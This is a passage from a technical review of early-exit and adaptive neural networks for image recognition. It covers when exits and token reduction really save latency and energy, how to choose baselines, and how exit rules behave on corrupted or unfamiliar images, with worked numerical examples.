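SAFE-KD met the target and used the least computation. Much of the saving seems to come from training with distillation. Without it, the network had a depth of 0.88 and an accuracy of 79.5 percent for the same target, because its weaker exits needed stricter thresholds. The error limit applies only to early exits, which is why the overall error can be 17.7 percent when the error among early exits is 4.8 percent. The full network's accuracy was 84.7 percent, so stopping early lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points.

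The guarantee is less secure than these results suggest. SAFE-KD is presented as a way to limit wrong answers, but its theory section describes the controlled event as a "confidence shortfall", in which the probability of the correct class is too low. Khazem's argument that the two usually occur together is plausible but isn't a proof. The method also needs at least about 500 calibration images, because its thresholds become very cautious with fewer.

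SAFE-KD's calibration can also understate the error of later exits, because it calibrates every exit on all the calibration images, while in use a later exit receives only those that earlier exits passed on. Suppose the second exit would accept 600 calibration images and get 24 of them wrong, an error of 4 percent. If 500 of those images have already left at the first exit, and the second exit would have gotten only 10 of them wrong, it actually answers the other 100 and gets 14 wrong, an error of 14 percent. A builder can avoid this by calibrating the exits in order, each on only the images that reach it, but will then need a larger calibration set to leave enough images for the later exits.

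## Measuring whether computation is really saved

An exit rule sets how many layers the average image goes through, but fewer layers or operations don't always mean less time. Gates and exits take time to run, and a device may spend much of its time on work that operation counts don't include. Some adaptive networks run slower than the static networks they are meant to replace.

### The cost of deciding

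Every image that reaches an exit pays for it, whether or not it stops there. If running the exit takes time g, stopping saves time s, and a share p of the images stop, the exit saves time on average only if

p × s > g

If an exit adds 10 percent to the original network's time and stopping there saves 60 percent, more than one image in six must stop there to reduce the average time. If only one in ten stops, the average time rises by 4 percent.

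This overhead matters most for small networks, where there is little time to save. In *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026), few images left MobileNetV2 early when the settings favoured accuracy, and the network ran at 0.85 to 0.95 times its original speed. Early exits made ResNet-152, a much larger network, 1.37 to 2.24 times as fast.

*LEAP* (2026), which adds early exits to a text transformer, measures the overhead more directly. At a threshold of 0.99, the model skipped almost no layers and ran at 0.69 times its original speed, so checking the exits apparently added about 45 percent to its running time. At 0.95, the number of layers run fell 1.80-fold and the model ran at 1.61 times its original speed. At 0.90, the number of layers run fell 2.58-fold, but the model ran at only 1.29 times its original speed.

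Operation counts miss much of this overhead because a GPU needs time to start each piece of work. It runs a network as a sequence of small programs called kernels, and Aperstein and Apartsin put the cost of launching one at about 8 microseconds on an A10G, a data-centre GPU. An exit made of ten kernels therefore takes at least 80 microseconds to launch, however little arithmetic it does. When their network processed one image at a time, launches took up most of its latency. For a batch of N images, they estimate the time per image as

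t_N = L / N + C

In a batch of N images, the time per image is L/N + C, where L is the launch time and C is the computing time per image. If L is 0.8 ms and C is 0.2 ms, an image takes 1.0 ms alone but 0.3 ms in a batch of eight. The formula underestimates the time per image in later layers because it divides the launch time among all N images, and only some of them reach those layers.

### Skipping regions of a feature map

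Moving data can take longer than the arithmetic. When a convolutional network skips some positions in a feature map, the GPU has to gather the remaining positions into a compact block, process them, and scatter the results back. The positions lie far apart in memory, so they are slow to read.

*Latency-aware Spatial-wise Dynamic Networks* (Han, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can do less computation and still run slower. When a gate decided separately for every position whether to skip it, a ResNet-101 used far fewer FLOPs than the static version but took longer on a V100, a server GPU. The paper's network, LASNet, uses coarse-grained skipping, which makes one decision for each square patch. The first stage of a ResNet has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. With 4 × 4 patches, the gate makes only 196 decisions, and the GPU can read neighbouring values together.

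They also fused several steps so that the GPU reads and writes the same data fewer times. This cut the latency of one block from 163 to 71 microseconds. Most of the gain came from fusing the gate with the block's first convolution, even though this adds arithmetic because that convolution then has to run on the whole feature map.

The coarse-grained ResNet-101 kept its accuracy with a target of 40 percent of the original FLOPs. Its estimated latency fell by 46 percent on a Jetson TX2, a small GPU for edge devices, and by 36 percent on the V100. The TX2 has less computing power and spends a larger share of its time on arithmetic, so its savings are closer to the 60 percent cut in operations. The estimates are for one image at a time and come from a model of the hardware, which Han and colleagues checked against measured timings of a single block.

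*Latency-aware Unified Dynamic Networks for Efficient Image Recognition* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to channels and whole layers. When a patch is as large as the feature map, skipping it means skipping the whole layer. The 2022 paper had rejected layer skipping because it harmed accuracy too much, but in the 2023 tests it gave the best trade-off for ResNet-101 on the V100, cutting predicted latency by about 53 percent at a batch size of 128.

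The table shows their results for an object detector built on a ResNet-50. Operations and latency are for the ResNet-50 alone. The last column is mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors.

| Version | Billion FLOPs | V100 | Jetson TX2 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 73.3 | 18.4 ms | 313.6 ms | 51.1 |
| Region skipping | 61.9 | 21.3 ms | 287.9 ms | 51.3 |
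| Layer skipping | 62.2 | 15.9 ms | 265.8 ms | 51.1 |
| Channel skipping | 50.3 | 15.0 ms | 222.0 ms | 50.7 |

Region skipping and layer skipping use almost the same number of FLOPs, but on the V100, region skipping takes 16 percent longer than the static network, while layer skipping takes 14 percent less time. On the TX2, both are faster than the static network.

### The break-even point for removing tokens

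Tokens are easier to gather than scattered positions in a feature map, but scoring, sorting or matching them still takes time. Trędowicz, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Calibrate to the Clock, Not to FLOPs*, model a step that removes r tokens as having a fixed cost f and an additional cost c for each token removed. Each removed token saves time s, which is the time that the rest of its block and all later blocks would have spent on it. The step saves r × s and costs f + r × c, so it reduces latency only if s is greater than c and

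r > f / (s − c)

For illustration, let f be 0.10 ms, s be 0.012 ms and c be 0.002 ms. The break-even point is 0.10 / (0.012 − 0.002) = 10 tokens. Removing 8 tokens saves 0.096 ms but adds 0.116 ms, so the model gets slower. Removing 40 tokens in one step saves a net 0.30 ms. Removing the same 40 in five steps of 8 would add a net 0.10 ms, even if each removed token still saved 0.012 ms, because every step adds the fixed 0.10 ms.

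Removing a token in a later block saves less time because fewer blocks remain. If the saving per token, s, falls to 0.006 ms, the break-even point rises to 25 tokens. If s falls to 0.002 ms, removing tokens never breaks even, however many are removed. This is a disadvantage for ToMe, which incurs the fixed overhead in every block, including the late ones.

Cutting multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) often fails to make a model faster. On a GH200, a recent server GPU, with a batch size of 32, 54 of 66 configurations of competing methods ran slower than the unreduced DeiT-S, although they cut MACs by a factor of up to 2.7. On DeiT-B, a larger transformer, merging 13 tokens per block slowed the model to 0.86 times its original speed on the same GPU and batch size. Trędowicz and colleagues' calibrated schedules gave 1.22 to 1.24 times the original speed and lost 0.54 points of accuracy.

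CalToR first times each kind of token reduction in each block on the target GPU. It then measures how much each reduction changes the model's predictions on 512 unlabelled images. Starting from the full set of tokens, it repeatedly adds the reduction that changes the predictions least per millisecond saved, then refines the best schedules. For each image model, the timing took at most 5 minutes and the calibration for the main speed targets took at most 16. CalToR produces one fixed schedule for a given GPU and batch size, so every image loses the same number of tokens.

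The next table compares ToMe with a calibrated schedule on DeiT-S. Both cut MACs by 42 to 43 percent.

| Batch size | Method | Time spent on reduction steps | Speed relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | ToMe | 27% | 1.05× |
| 256 | Calibrated | 12% | 1.36× |
| 32 | ToMe | About half | 0.59× |
| 32 | Calibrated | 8% | 1.30× |

At batch 32, the calibrated schedule removes its tokens in just two steps. When Trędowicz and colleagues ran the same search but measured MACs instead of time, all 14 DeiT-S schedules it produced were slower than the original model at this batch size. This is strong evidence that speed depends on whether the search measures time or MACs, as well as on which tokens are removed.

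A schedule calibrated for one batch size may work less well at another. On the three smaller models, schedules calibrated at batch 256 kept only 72 to 90 percent of their speedup at batch 32. With one image at a time, none of the configurations tested, including earlier CalToR schedules, made DeiT-S faster on the GH200. The best gain on DeiT-B was 2.2 percent. Much larger transformers gained more, up to 14.7 percent on the GH200 and 46.2 percent on an older A100.

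The time per block also rises in jumps as the number of tokens grows. Going from 128 to 129 tokens increased it by 6.5 to 9.3 percent on three of the models, probably because GPUs process tokens in groups of fixed size. Removing one more token can therefore save several percent of a block's time or almost none.

### Batches whose images stop at different points

Larger batches help token reduction because more images share the fixed overhead, but they tend to reduce the speedup from early exits. On an L4 GPU, *LEAP* reports a speedup of 1.61 times for single inputs, 1.32 times at a batch size of 8 and 1.24 times at 32.

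Part of the reason is that images leaving early make the remaining batch smaller, and GPUs process small batches inefficiently. According to *Resource Allocation for Multiuser Edge Inference with Batching and Early Exiting* (2022), the time for a batch is roughly a large constant plus a moderate amount per image. In *EdgeServing* (2026), ResNets with early exits took on average only 2 to 3 times as long to process a batch of 10 images as to process 1. Shrinking a batch from 10 images to 1 would therefore save only half to two thirds of the time.

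Suppose each half of a network takes 4 ms per batch plus 0.1 ms per image. A batch of 32 takes 7.2 ms for each half, or 14.4 ms in total. If 24 images stop halfway, the other 8 need 4.8 ms for the second half, and the total is 12.0 ms. Average computation per image falls by 37.5 percent, but total time falls by only 17 percent.

Some software can't remove finished images from a batch, so the whole batch runs until the last image stops. If each image has a 75 percent chance of stopping halfway, all the images in a batch of 32 will do so only about once in 10,000 batches, and the network would almost never save any time.

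A server could instead hold unfinished images until it has enough for a full batch, but this delays them. Specialised chips have a similar problem. The hardware designs in *ATHEENA* (2023) attach an identifier to each image because images finish out of order, and one path through the chip may have to stall while another delivers its results. *Fluid Batching* (2022), which schedules early-exit networks on edge chips, notes that the earlier systems it reviews considered only one input at a time. Savings measured that way are weak evidence of what a server would save when processing images in batches.

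### Slow images and changing hardware

The mean time per image can fall while the slowest images take longer. In the earlier network, whose exits use 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 of the full computation with a mean of 0.53, one image in five runs to the end. If each of the two early exits adds 3 percent to the time, these images take 6 percent longer than in the original network. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of images finish, also rises by 6 percent, even though the mean is much lower. A camera system that must finish every frame before the next one arrives would be worse off.

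A device's speed can also change while it runs. In *EdgeServing*, repeated timings varied by less than 3 percent, so a table of latencies measured in advance was accurate enough to choose exits. *UniExit*, however, reports that three early-exit systems for vision and one for language met most deadlines when the device's clock frequency was fixed but missed many more when it varied. Heat and other programs can have the same effect, so a table measured on a cool, idle device may not hold later.

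UniExit predicts the time to the next exit from the current clock frequencies and load. The network continues only if

elapsed time + predicted time + safety margin ≤ time limit

Suppose the limit is 20 ms, 12 ms have elapsed, and the next stage is predicted to take 5 ms. With a margin of 1 ms, the total is 18 ms, so the network continues. If a lower clock frequency raises the prediction to 9 ms, the total is 22 ms, so the network stops and answers. UniExit met more than 95 percent of deadlines when it ran one model at a time. But its rule does not take confidence into account, so the network keeps processing easy images whenever there is time and doesn't save as much computation as it could.

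### Energy and memory

*Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (Millar, Haddadi and Madhavapeddy, 2025) explains why energy use doesn't follow operation counts. Fetching a number from distant memory can use 10 to more than 100 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, arithmetic used only about 10 percent of the energy, and moving data used the rest. A gate that skips arithmetic but still reads the whole feature map may therefore save little energy.

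An adaptive network can use more memory even when it takes less time. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* reports a significant increase in memory use after adding exits, which could rule out even a fast adaptive network on a small device.

### A measurement procedure

A builder can check whether an adaptive network really saves computation as follows.

1. Use the target device, with the software, numerical precision and power settings planned for deployment. Let it warm up, and run the other programs that will share it.
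2. Use the real batch size and the real pattern of arrivals. For a single camera, this usually means one image at a time.
3. Use a realistic mix of images. Timing one image repeatedly measures only the route that image takes.
4. Time the whole process from image to answer, including gates, exits, sorting and data transfers. Discard the first runs, and wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock.
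5. Report the mean, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the share of missed deadlines.
6. Measure energy over a long run and divide by the number of images.
7. Record peak memory use, and measure accuracy on the same images as the cost.

Aperstein and Apartsin used 50 warm-up runs and 500 timed runs for each configuration, and read the power 1,000 times a second. Five hundred runs are enough for a mean, but only five of them lie above the 99th percentile, so measuring the slowest cases takes many more runs. If an image takes 1 ms, there is only about one power reading per image, so it is better to measure power over a long run.

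Timing tests should use the batch size expected in deployment, even for a small component. Patne and colleagues designed DART for edge devices but timed its difficulty estimator on a GPU with a batch size of 128. The estimator needs only 78,900 FLOPs, but kernel launches could make it much slower relative to the rest of the network when images arrive one at a time.

### Choosing the baselines

An adaptive network needs to be compared with both the full model and the original network, which has no exits or gates. Comparing it with the full model shows what stopping or skipping changes. But the full model may be slower than the original network, so using it as the only baseline could overstate how much time the adaptive network saves.

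Neither of these shows whether adaptation was the best way to save time. To find out, the builder needs to compare the adaptive network with a smaller static one that has the same measured speed and was trained with equal care. If the static network is just as accurate, it is usually the better choice, because its latency is predictable and it has no thresholds to maintain.

Timings from Trędowicz and colleagues allow a rough comparison between token reduction and smaller static models. On the GH200 at batch size 256, DeiT-S is 2.3 times as fast as DeiT-B but less accurate (79.8 percent compared with 81.8). A calibrated token-reduction schedule makes DeiT-B 1.5 times as fast, with an accuracy of 80.7 percent. Interpolating between the two static models suggests that one with this speed would reach 80.7 to 81.1 percent. Token reduction may therefore be no more accurate than an equally fast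 static model, although it avoids training one.

Comparing methods at equal speed can also change which one looks best. At 1.5 times fewer MACs, DiffRate was the most accurate of CalToR's competitors on four of five models. At a measured speedup of 1.25 times on the GH200 at batch 256, it ranked between seventh and tenth on three of those models and didn't reach that speed on the fourth. The best competitor at that speedup was usually grid pruning, a simple one-step method that spends little time choosing tokens. CalToR's median advantage over it was only 0.25 points.

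Measured speeds can vary by a few percent between sessions, so Trędowicz and colleagues timed competing methods in the same session as the unreduced model. A builder who instead compares against a published speed could mistake this variation for a small improvement.

### What composite scores hide

Some papers combine accuracy and cost in a single number. Patne and colleagues propose the Difficulty-Aware Efficiency Score (DAES):

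DAES = accuracy × speedup × energy ratio / (1 + α)

The energy ratio is the static network's energy divided by the adaptive network's, and α is the difficulty score of the images. For LeViT-192, DART scores 14.8 times as high as the static network (7.77 compared with 0.52), even though its accuracy is lower (80.3 percent compared with 96.9). The speedup of 3.58 and the energy ratio of 5.00 together multiply the score by 17.9, which outweighs the lost accuracy.

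The score also counts speed twice. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the energy ratio already includes the speedup. At constant power, the score grows with the square of the speedup but only in proportion to accuracy. A program that guesses at random among the ten classes would score higher than the static LeViT-192 if it used the same power and ran 3.2 times as fast.

The average α is 0.85 for every model on CIFAR-10, so dividing by 1 + α divides all their scores by 1.85 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The division therefore doesn't make the score usefully sensitive to difficulty or show whether a network does well on the harder images. The published score for BranchyNet on VGG-16 also doesn't fit the formula. It is listed as 4.63, but the reported accuracy, speedup and energy ratio give 2.04.

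A builder can avoid these problems by first setting a minimum accuracy, then comparing latency and energy separately among the networks that meet it. For example, if users would accept losing at most three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, DART's three convolutional networks would qualify, but its three LeViT models would lose too much accuracy.

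## Testing early exits on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Developers usually choose exit thresholds using clean images that resemble the training data. Fog, noise or an unfamiliar image style can change both the network's answer at each exit and its confidence in that answer. The network may then stop too early on some images and run longer than planned on others. Testing for this requires changing the images while keeping the thresholds fixed.

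### A test with frozen thresholds

The test can run as follows.

1. Set the thresholds on clean validation images, using for each exit only the images that reach it. Don't change them afterwards.
2. Run every test image through the full model once, and save each exit's answer and confidence. ImageNet-C has 75 versions of 50,000 images, so this takes 3.75 million runs. The tester can then work out where any exit rule based on those outputs would have stopped, without running the network again.
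3. For each corruption and severity, report the accuracy, the mean computation and the share of images that leave at each exit.
4. Report the full model's accuracy on the same images.
5. Add static networks of equal cost, trained on the same data with the same augmentation.

*Adaptive AI* reports the share of clean images that leave at each exit for a range of thresholds. A test under distribution shift needs the same breakdown for each corruption, because accuracy may drop unnoticed when mean computation falls.

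Comparing an early-exit network with its full model shows how much of the accuracy loss on corrupted images comes from stopping early. Suppose the early-exit network's accuracy falls from 75 percent on clean images to 46 percent in heavy fog, while the full model's falls from 76 to 52 percent. The early-exit network loses 29 points and the full model loses 24, so stopping early accounts for the other 5. A better exit rule might recover those 5 points, but recovering the other 24 would require a more robust backbone.

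A test should compare the adaptive network with a static network that uses the same amount of computation on clean images. If the adaptive network uses more computation on foggy images, the test should also include a static network that matches this higher amount. Otherwise, the extra computation could make the adaptive network look more robust than it is.

To diagnose a drop in accuracy, a tester can choose a new threshold using the corrupted images. If this recovers most of the lost accuracy, the exits still rank images well and the old threshold was in the wrong place. If no threshold helps, the exits themselves need improving. The retuned result doesn't belong in the main table, because a deployed system won't have labelled images of conditions it hasn't encountered. Thresholds from risk control need the same test, because their guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution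 as those used to set the threshold.

### What exits could gain on corrupted images, and what they do gain

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, by Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), is an early study of this question. They attached six exits to a VGG-16 and a ResNet-56, at the positions Kaya and colleagues recommend, and trained each network together with its exits on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They held back 5,000 training images to choose thresholds, then tested the networks on clean images and on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

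They tried three exit rules. The confidence rule used thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, and if no exit was confident enough, the network returned its most confident answer. The patience rule stopped after one to five consecutive exits agreed. The nearest-neighbour rule, which was new, found the 50 or 200 training images whose features at each exit were closest to those of the test image. The network stopped if the exit gave enough of these neighbours the same label it gave the test image.

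For comparison, they calculated the results of an ideal rule that stops at the first exit that gives the correct answer and runs to the end if none does. This rule can't be used in practice because it needs the correct label. The table shows most of the results, averaged over three runs, with computation given as a share of the static network's.

| Network and test set | Static accuracy | Ideal-rule accuracy | Ideal-rule computation |
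|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 26% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 80.1% | 44% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 83.6% | 45% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100-C | 42.2% | 60.3% | 62% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10-C | 70.4% | 80.3% | 39% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100-C | 46.4% | 61.5% | 57% |

On corrupted images, the ideal rule adds 10 to 18 points of accuracy. Mehra and colleagues report that it saves an average of 40 percent of computation. They label the last column of their table a reduction, but they list the static network at 100, so the numbers are almost certainly computation used as a percentage of the static network's. The savings would then be 56 to 61 percent on CIFAR-10-C and 38 to 43 percent on CIFAR-100-C.

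The real rules also reduced computation, but they were only about 1 point more accurate than the last layer. On average, the gap between the real rules and the ideal one was about 5 points wider on corrupted images than on clean ones, and using more computation didn't close it.

The ideal rule is a generous standard, though, because it counts an image as correct if any of seven answers, including the last layer's, is right. Seven random guesses would include the right class 52 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7 percent on CIFAR-100. Mehra and colleagues checked that their networks beat random guessing, but if some exits answer "cat" and others "dog" for a picture of a cat, the rule still counts the image as correct, even though the network hasn't recognised the animal. A rule that doesn't use the label probably can't gain all of the 10 to 18 points.

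### Underthinking and overthinking

To find out where the real rules lose accuracy, Mehra and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. Let O be the set of images that at least one exit gets right, with the last layer counted as an exit. For an image x in O, let ℓ*(x) be the first exit that is right and ℓ(x) the exit at which the rule stops. Then

underthinking U = share of O with ℓ(x) < ℓ*(x)

overthinking V = share of O with ℓ(x) > ℓ*(x) and a wrong answer at ℓ(x)

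Kaya and colleagues had defined destructive overthinking only for images that the last layer gets wrong. The definition here covers a wrong answer at whichever exit the rule chooses.

Every image in O that the network gets wrong is a case of one or the other, so for N test images

accuracy = (|O| / N) × (1 − U − V)

The ideal rule's accuracy is |O| / N, the share of images with at least one right exit. If that share is 80 percent, a rule that underthinks on 9 percent of those images and overthinks on another 6 percent has an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 percent.

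Two invented images show how the mistakes arise. The first two exits of a network give these answers and confidences:

| Image | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in snow | "ship", 0.86 | "truck", 0.92 |
| Cat with heavy noise | "cat", 0.83 | "dog", 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.80, both images stop at the first exit, where the network classifies the cat correctly but misclassifies the truck (underthinking). With a threshold of 0.90, both continue to the second exit, where it classifies the truck correctly but misclassifies the cat (overthinking). Accuracy is 50 percent at both thresholds, but 0.90 requires more computation. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy falls to zero because the truck stops at the first exit and the cat continues to the second, so the network misclassifies both.

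Raising the threshold can move an image to a later exit but never to an earlier one. Underthinking can therefore only fall or stay the same, because an image that already reached its first correct exit will still reach it. Overthinking tends to rise, because some images that would have stopped with a correct answer continue to a wrong one, but it can also fall if an image moves from a wrong answer to an exit that is right again. In Mehra and colleagues' experiments, the fall in underthinking and the rise in overthinking roughly cancelled out. Both kinds of mistake were more common on corrupted images than on clean ones under all three rules.

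Mehra and colleagues mainly blame poor calibration. On corrupted data, calibration error rose at every exit. More images had a right answer at one exit and a wrong one later, which they also attribute to poor calibration. The nearest-neighbour rule doesn't rely on softmax confidence, but it failed in a similar way. Corrupted images were often closest to training images of a single wrong class, so the neighbours had the same label and the network stopped.

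Calibration is probably only part of the explanation. If corruption made an exit equally overconfident about every image, a higher threshold would compensate. In the example above, no threshold works because the first exit is more confident about its wrong answer than about its right one. Kubaty and colleagues showed on clean data that better calibration does little to correct this kind of ranking error.

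### Retraining the exits or updating their statistics

Mehra and colleagues tested two existing methods for making networks more robust. One of them, AugMix, blends several randomly altered copies of each training image and penalises the network when its predictions for different blends of the same image disagree. They applied the penalty at every exit. On corrupted images, calibration improved, predictions from different exits conflicted less, and both underthinking and overthinking fell. Accuracy rose and the gap between the real and ideal rules narrowed, although it was still wider than on clean data.

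The other method needs no retraining. It uses the incoming images to recompute the mean and variance with which batch normalisation rescales each channel. The network normally uses values stored during training, but these no longer fit when noise or fog changes the statistics. Recomputing them raised accuracy on corrupted data by about 10 points. Underthinking and overthinking barely changed, so by the formula above, most of the improvement must come from a larger O. More images had at least one right exit, but the rule failed on about the same share of those images.

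A builder could use both methods, since AugMix improves the choice of exit and updated statistics improve the answers available. But updating the statistics requires a batch of images from similar conditions. A fixed camera can collect one over a few minutes of fog, but this is harder for a server that receives mixed images from many users. Most vision transformers don't use batch normalisation, so they can't use this method.

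### From photographs to drawings

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and there is little evidence on how exits behave on larger ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Mehra and colleagues' experiment using ImageNet-C and reported results for each exit. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports a small test that covers only one kind of corruption, Gaussian blur. A MobileNet with exits was trained on clean images from CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, then classified increasingly blurred ones. The paper's method, which adds a trained scoring module to each exit, did better than the existing exit rules it was tested against.

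Kubaty and colleagues ran the most informative recent test, using DomainNet, a collection of images that shows the same classes in six styles. They trained an early-exit ResNet-34 on the photographs and tested it on all six styles. The table gives its accuracy at three average budgets, followed by its calibration error before and after temperature scaling.

| Test images | 25% | 50% | 75% | Error before | Error after |
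|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 58.2% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Clip art | 18.2% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Paintings | 17.6% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sketches | 9.3% | 17.3% | 22.5% | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Infographics | 5.7% | 10.7% | 14.4% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Quick drawings | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Cutting computation reduces accuracy more on unfamiliar images. Lowering the average budget from 75 to 50 percent reduces accuracy by less than 3 points on photographs but by about 7 on clip art and paintings. A builder who chose the 50 percent budget by testing only on photographs would therefore underestimate the loss on other kinds of images. Each row of the table holds the average budget constant, so the table doesn't show how much computation the network would use if its thresholds stayed fixed.

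Temperature scaling nearly removed the calibration error on photographs but increased it on all five other styles. (The paper's text reports a decrease on unseen domains, but its table shows an increase.) This is probably because the original network was underconfident. Its training blended images and labels, which tends to lower confidence. Scaling raised its confidence to match its accuracy on photographs, and that level was far too high for clip art. The original network's lower confidence happened to suit the unfamiliar images better.

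Kubaty and colleagues' method, failure prediction, beat calibrated confidence in 10 of the 15 comparisons on the unfamiliar styles, but never by much more than a point. It was worse on infographics at all three budgets. Neither method makes an exit rule reliable on images this different from the training set.

### Adjusting the threshold while the network runs

If thresholds set on clean data don't suit new conditions, a network could keep adjusting them during use, but it would have no correct labels to use. Bajpai and Hanawal propose a method called UAT, which replaces the missing labels with a learned reliability score.

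UAT first trains a small linear layer, g, together with the exits. It takes an exit's class probabilities and outputs a score, which should be high when the answer is trustworthy. For exit i, the loss is

L_i = CE × (1 + g) + max(0, c − φ)²

CE is the exit's ordinary cross-entropy, φ is the share of images with a g of at least 0.5, and c is the share that the exit gets right. Raising g from 0 to 1 adds 2.0 to the loss for an image with a cross-entropy of 2.0, but only 0.1 for an image with a cross-entropy of 0.1. Training therefore lowers g most on images that the exit gets badly wrong. The last term stops g from falling to zero everywhere.

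In use, UAT treats the choice of threshold as a multi-armed bandit, which is the problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The options are ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1.0. For each image, UAT does the following:

1. Choose a threshold τ.
2. At each exit, multiply the softmax confidence C by g, and stop at the first exit where C × g is at least τ.
3. Calculate the reward, r = C × g − λi, where i is the layer at which the network stopped and λ is a price per layer.
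4. Update the average reward for that threshold.

Suppose one threshold stops an image at layer 4, with a confidence of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.8, while a higher one stops it at layer 10, with a confidence of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.9. If λ is 0.01, the rewards are 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.68 and 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.755, so the higher threshold does better. If λ is 0.05, the rewards are 0.52 and 0.355, so the lower threshold does better. In the main experiments, Bajpai and Hanawal set λ to 0.01 divided by the number of layers. Running the whole network then lowers the reward by only 0.01, so depth matters mainly when two thresholds have almost equal scores before the depth penalty.

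To choose a threshold in step 1, UAT takes the one with the largest value of

Q(τ) + γ × √(ln t / N(τ))

Q is the threshold's average reward so far, N is the number of times UAT has tried it, t is the number of images so far and γ controls how much UAT explores. After 1,000 images, with γ = 1, a threshold with an average of 0.74 over 600 trials scores 0.74 + 0.11 = 0.85. One with an average of 0.72 over 20 trials scores 0.72 + 0.59 = 1.31, so UAT tries it again. The second term shrinks as a threshold is tried more often, so UAT's choice comes to depend mainly on the average reward.

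Bajpai and Hanawal prove that, over enough images, the risk is likely to stay within a tolerance ε of the risk at the best single threshold. The proof assumes that g is close to the true probability that the answer is right, but nothing in the training loss ensures that a g of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of being right. They acknowledge that UAT depends on the quality of g. This matters most under a distribution shift, because UAT learns g from the training data and doesn't update it in use. If fog makes g too high on wrong answers, the bandit will favour thresholds that accept them.

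The proof also assumes that each threshold's expected reward is constant. The algorithm averages rewards over all past images, so it responds slowly when the expected reward changes. If a threshold's average reward is 0.80 on 10,000 summer images and 0.60 on the next 1,000 winter images, its overall average is still 0.78. A builder who expects such changes could average over recent images only.

Most of the tests use language models or BLIP-2, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. In the most relevant test here, BLIP-2 was trained on clean photographs and then wrote captions for photographs with added Gaussian noise. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure similarity to captions written by people, with the speedup in brackets.

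| Noise level | Full model | Risk control with a fixed threshold | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 142.5 | 134.3 (1.47×) | 139.7 (1.70×) |
| 0.5 | 133.2 | 126.4 (1.54×) | 130.5 (1.77×) |
| 1.0 | 128.6 | 116.9 (1.68×) | 125.5 (1.81×) |

UAT stayed about 3 points below the full model at every noise level, while the fixed threshold fell almost 12 points behind at the highest. But UAT was already 5.4 points ahead of the fixed threshold at the lowest level, so more than half of its 8.6-point lead at the highest may have little to do with adapting to noise. Both methods also sped up as the noise increased, so they did less work on the images that were hardest to read.

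The reliability score, g, seems to matter more than the bandit. On clean captions, UAT had a speedup of 1.79 with or without g in its reward, but its score on BLEU-4, another measure of caption quality, was 43.3 with g and 39.2 without it. These results don't include a comparison with a fixed threshold on C × g, which would show how much the online adjustment adds. Anyone building an image classifier would have to run that comparison themselves.

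### Early exits against misleading backgrounds

Corruption makes an image harder to read. In dataset bias, a different kind of shift, the training images contain accidental associations, such as buses that usually appear in front of balloons. A network can learn to recognise the balloons and then fail on a bus in a street. In *OccamNets*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) argue that a deep network has more opportunity to combine such clues, and that using only as much depth as each image needs should make the network more robust.

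Their network uses a gate at each exit, which learns to predict whether that exit's answer is right. The next exit then trains mostly on the images that the gate would pass on, with the weight

w = 1 − g + 0.1

where g is the gate's score. An image with a gate score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.9. A second change encourages each exit to base its answer on a small part of the picture. During training, positions with below-average evidence for the correct class must predict all classes equally.

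The tests used three biased datasets. In 95 percent of the training images in Biased MNIST, each handwritten digit appears with its own colour, size, background texture and neighbouring letters. None of these clues helps on the test images. COCO-on-Places pastes objects onto backgrounds that don't match those in training. BAR shows people's actions in unusual settings. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with an OccamNet based on it.

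| Dataset | ResNet-18 | OccamNet | Images that leave before the last exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 36.8% | 65.0% | 87% |
| COCO-on-Places | 35.6% | 43.4% | 50% |
| BAR | 51.3% | 52.6% | 44% |

The improvement on Biased MNIST is large and also appeared with two other backbones. On BAR, the difference is within the variation between runs. OccamNet was only 0.9 points less accurate than the ResNet on COCO-on-Places test images with the same backgrounds as the training images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among its five highest scores) was 92.1 percent, compared with 92.6 for the ResNet.

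Shrestha and colleagues also tested the design with parts removed. With a single exit at the end, accuracy on Biased MNIST fell to 35.9 percent, about the same as the plain ResNet. With several exits but no limit on the area used, it was 48.2 percent. The benefit therefore depends on both the multiple exits and the area limit. These tests don't show whether stopping early itself helps, because having several exits also changes how the shared layers train. Running the same trained network to its last exit on every image would answer this with almost no extra work.

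### Running longer on harder problems

A recurrent network can keep working on a hard image by repeating the same layers, whereas an early-exit network has to stop at its last layer. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues combined recurrent image networks with Graves's halting method and tested them on problems harder than any in training (*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, 2023).

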